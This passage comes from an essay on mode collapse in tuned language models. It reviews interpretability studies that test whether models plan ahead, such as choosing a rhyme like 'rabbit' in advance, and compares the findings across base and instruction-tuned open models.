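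Shared training text is a much better explanation than similar goals for why two of the advertisements contain the same phrase. A defender of goal pursuit could reply that companies reward similar qualities, so their models might acquire similar goals. Such goals might explain why every advertisement is upbeat, but they don't explain the repeated phrase, because thousands of others would sell a phone case equally well.

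Schaeffer and colleagues also changed the prompts, which provides a limited test of disturbance. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and sorted the answers by main idea. With the plain request, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers they could classify. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell to 34% or 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. One of these rewordings told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The share of answers they could not classify also rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so the real change in variety is uncertain. The usual answer therefore became somewhat less common when the prompt discouraged it, which fits a default that depends on the prompt and is hard to reconcile with strong pursuit of that answer.

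## Whether tuned models plan towards an ending

Soon after ChatGPT came out, gwern noticed that it could write long runs of flawless rhyming verse, which OpenAI's earlier models had not managed convincingly. The rhymes seemed too reliable for a model that ended one line with any plausible word and chose a word that rhymed and made sense only at the last token of the next line. Gwern suspected that tuned models look ahead more than base models do.

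Christiano guessed instead that tuned models look ahead about as much as base models but give the results much more weight. Suppose a base model always works out a few coherent ways a text could continue. Next-token training teaches it to raise the probability of the first word of each only slightly, because most texts continue differently. Tuning then repeatedly rewards those coherent continuations, so the model learns to rely on them. This applies the amplification account to whole continuations instead of single tokens.

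### Why output probabilities can't settle it

Christiano thought outsiders could test his guess through OpenAI's interface, using only the models' outputs. Gwern doubted it because a base model often does something other than finish the rhyme, such as ending the poem and commenting on it, or starting another poem. If a base model rhymes in 40% of couplets and does something else in the other 60%, tuning could raise the rate to 100% just by stopping the model from doing something else. The tuned model would look like a better planner without planning any more than before.

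A tuned model could also plan more than its outputs show. It might consider more rhymes than its base model and then put nearly all its probability on the safest one. Forcing the model to continue text it would never have written doesn't help much either, because it may do badly just because the text is unlike its own. Gwern suggested the question as a test case for interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a model.

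Gwern also thought that ChatGPT's skill was partly an illusion. Its rhymed quatrains seemed to draw on a stock of memorised rhymes, and when gwern asked it to explain a new pun, it gave six different explanations, all wrong. However, another reader tried it on unusual words and found that it got many of the rhymes right. Gwern thought the model avoided hard rhymes by keeping to verse where the next rhyme is always easy. That would make the collapse a product of looking ahead, but raters' preference for rhyme could have taught the model the same habit without it.

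### How to test for planning inside a model

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal state for that token. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a later word from those numbers in Llama 2.

A probe that predicts a model's later output doesn't show that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its numbers far ahead, although the model only needs to add two each time. Mode collapse makes this problem worse, because if a model ends every story with a wedding, anyone can predict the ending without a probe.

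Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model's internal representation of a later word must cause it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that make room for the later one, which they call backward planning. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" anyway, so it has not planned backward.

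To run such a test, researchers must remove one idea without changing the rest. They train a second network to represent the model's internal state as a small number of active features, each ideally standing for one thing, such as rabbits or the end of a line of verse. They can then weaken or strengthen a feature at one point in the text, let the model continue, and see which words change.

### The carrot and the rabbit

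Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in March 2025 on the tuned model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote that his hunger "was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with its last word, since "like a starving" suits a rabbit but not a habit. The researchers also traced part of the mechanism, finding that the "rabbit" features strengthened a group of features that are usually active just before phrases such as "like a".

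They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", it wrote about shelves of stories that were "vibrant and green", which lost the rhyme but led naturally to the new last word.

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and it is the clearest evidence that a tuned model can choose words to set up a later one. The evidence comes from a small number of examples, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because only Anthropic can inspect the model's internals. The experiment also involved only the tuned model, so it doesn't show whether tuning contributed to the planning.

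### Planning and improvising in a small model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this kind of experiment into a procedure for labelling a model's choices as planning or improvisation. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two criteria:

- It encodes the later token. Every feature pushes some tokens' logits up and others down, and the later token must be among those that the feature pushes up most.
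- It influences the text on the way there. When the researchers subtract the feature early and let the model continue, the next token changes, at least one token after that changes too, and the later token never appears.

In improvisation, a feature for the later token affects the output only just before the model writes that token. Nainani and colleagues excluded cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt, because the model might only be referring back to it. They also excluded cases where the subtraction produced nonsense, since damaging a model can remove a word whether or not the model had planned it.

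They applied the procedure to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It has 26 layers with roughly 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at 100 positions would take over 40 million experiments for one prompt. They narrowed the search to the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position that best explained the next token, then tested related combinations in groups.

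Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nothing in the model met both criteria. It had some features for sounds and others for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Its features for "habit" made a difference only at the final word. Gemma seems to have found its rhyme only when it reached that word, while Haiku had prepared its rhyme from the start of the line.

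Gemma did plan in some short Python exercises. Nainani and colleagues took the first 60 that the instruction-tuned version solved and could label 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one exercise, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. Python counts from zero, so the line needed a 1 near its end to refer to that item. A feature for this 1 was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote the 1, and the program failed its test.

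The base version of Gemma solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 exercises, all six would have been on planned ones only about 1.3% of the time. The planned exercises may have been harder, though. The tuned version solved all 24, but its score is uninformative here because the researchers had picked exercises it could solve.

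The base model often planned as well, but less successfully. One exercise was to produce the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid and have the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Both models planned for the 2 in the last bracket, but the base model also planned for a minus sign, which led it to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the base model produced the right formula. Another exercise was to find the largest number that a set of digits could form. The tuned model planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned towards the word "max" and never sorted them.

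Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines planning that the base model already does. The pyramid exercise fits Christiano's guess particularly well, since the base model had two plans and the tuned model kept only the better one. Dropping alternative plans could also make a model's stories more alike, but nobody measured variety in these experiments. The comparison used only a few exercises in one small model. Its features came from a network trained on the base model, so they may describe the tuned model less accurately.

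### Rhymes in 23 open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method that works on many models. They collected 85 opening lines for each of ten rhymes and calculated the difference between a model's average internal state at the end of lines with one rhyme and at the end of lines with another. To push the model from the first rhyme towards the second, they added this difference at a single point, either the last word of the opening line or the line break after it.

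Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all of the 23 base and instruction-tuned models tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one.

They then tested whether the words in the middle of a line prepared for its rhyme. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. In one example, the model saw only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that this came from a poem. If the model had chosen those words to lead to a rhyme, a word like "trick" should come up unusually often. All the models gave the original rhyme more often than chance.

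A poem's subject could produce some of this without planning. A first line about the night makes a second line about stars more likely, which in turn makes the word "light" more likely. But when Maar and colleagues kept the first lines and pushed the model towards another rhyme, the middle of the new second line favoured the new rhyme about as strongly. This largely answers the objection, although an average over 85 lines ending in words like "night" and "light" may still reflect some of their subject matter.

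The same method worked on questions with short answers. When the researchers pushed a model from answering "an eye" towards "a heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This happened in every model, but it shows planning only one word ahead.

Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on these rhyming measures than their base versions. Gwern's objection applies here too, because the tuned models also rhymed more often and all the measures rose with rhyme frequency. Suppose two models plan equally well whenever they write a rhyme, but the base model rhymes in half its couplets and the tuned model in 90%. The tuned model will score higher on average without planning any better. A fairer comparison would include only couplets that both versions rhyme reliably.

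### "An accountant" and the pressure to plan

Hanna and Ameisen first tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the correct article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Removing those features made it worse at choosing "an". When a model had chosen the wrong article, making these features five times stronger often corrected the mistake, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

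Couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen could push the largest models towards a new rhyme, and up to about 40% of the models' lines then ended in it. But the middle of the new line prepared for the new rhyme no better than the middle of the old line did. They conclude that these models anticipate a rhyme but don't work backward from it to choose the words before it. The exceptions were a few local phrases such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" seemed to help produce the whole phrase.

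Hanna and Ameisen also give a reason to expect more planning after reinforcement learning. In next-token training, the text supplies every earlier token. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still sees the correct "an" at the next step, so failing to plan does little harm. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. This would explain why tuned models might plan more, as gwern suspected, but Hanna and Ameisen did not test this hypothesis.

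### Where a model keeps the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model stores the coming rhyme. They used Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in many of these models, more easily in the larger ones.

Ma and Rui then checked whether the models used that information. They ran a model on two versions of a line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". They copied the internal state at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how many of the resulting couplets rhymed with "fear". The table gives the averages over five such pairs of lines when they replaced the state in every layer at once.

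| Model | New rhyme after a change at the last word | New rhyme after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on rhyme information stored at the line break. In its early layers the rhyme depended on the word "fright" itself, and from about the 30th of its 62 layers it depended on the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. All the other models took the rhyme from the earlier rhyming word when they needed it and hardly used the information at the line break, even though a probe could find the rhyme there too.

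The exact percentages are uncertain because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines. They also gave the models the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and scored only whether the line ended in the new rhyme. Their result therefore shows where a model keeps the rhyme, but gives little evidence of whether the rhyme shaped the words before it.

### Why the verdicts differ

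Maar and colleagues call planning a universal mechanism that appears in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, while the other studies of open models find little planning in couplets. Much of the disagreement comes from the tests using different criteria for planning.

Nainani and colleagues looked for an early feature that encodes a particular later word. A model that represents only the sound its line should end in would fail this test, and Gemma-2-2B did have features for sounds. Maar and colleagues counted a whole family of rhymes as the target. When they tried to push models towards one word within a family, such as "night" or "light", the effect was much weaker, changing the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Most of these smaller models may therefore be poor at choosing a specific word early, as Haiku did with "rabbit".

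The studies also tested the middle words differently. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the middle words could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. That push can lead the model to the rhyme whatever the middle words are, so any slight preparation in them is hard to detect.

The position of the change also matters. Maar and colleagues usually got their best results by changing the model's state at the last word of the first line. This is a little like replacing the word "wing" with "light", so any model that can rhyme would end the next line differently, whether or not it plans. At the line break, they found a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma 2.

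But a model that keeps going back to the rhyming word could be doing so from the start of the second line, with the rhyme influencing each word it writes, rather than improvising the ending. The regeneration results suggest that many models do this to some degree. Most likely, open models of this size represent the required sound early, and it affects some of the nearby words, but they seldom select the final word in advance.

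### From a rhyme to the end of a story

Haiku prepared for "rabbit" because the prompt required a rhyme with "grab it", and a different first line would have called for a different word. The wedding parties, however, appeared whatever the prompt. If planning explains them, the model must have represented a wedding early in stories that gave it no reason to, and then chosen events that led to it.

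Planning towards an ending would also have to span much more text than planning a rhyme. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. When they trained probes on ordinary text, predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses based on how common each token is. Those probes looked for exact tokens and could have missed a looser plan, such as one to end happily. Hanna and Ameisen mention work by Dong and colleagues, who had models write stories and could predict some features of each story from the model's internal state before the story began. This is closer to the question about endings, but it shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it to choose the events.

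Base models plan too. Nainani and colleagues found planning in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, and the base models in Maar and colleagues' study also prepared for their rhymes. Planning therefore can't by itself explain why tuned models collapse and base models mostly don't. It does show that language models have some of the machinery required by the strongest form of the goal claim, the one about mechanism. But a model that only sharpened the probabilities of whole texts would also need to look ahead. Supporting the goal-pursuit account would require evidence that tuning directs this planning towards one ending from many starting points.

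None of the studies cited here tested a collapsed output in this way. A story's ending would be harder to test than a rhyme, because a model can write a happy ending in thousands of ways without using any particular word. Hanna and Ameisen discuss a similar difficulty with hidden goals that never produce one telltale token. They suggest working back from a broader action, such as refusing a request, and note that few researchers have tried this.

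OpenAI never released the weights of text-davinci-002 or the wedding model, so outsiders can use these methods only on open models that collapse in a similar way.
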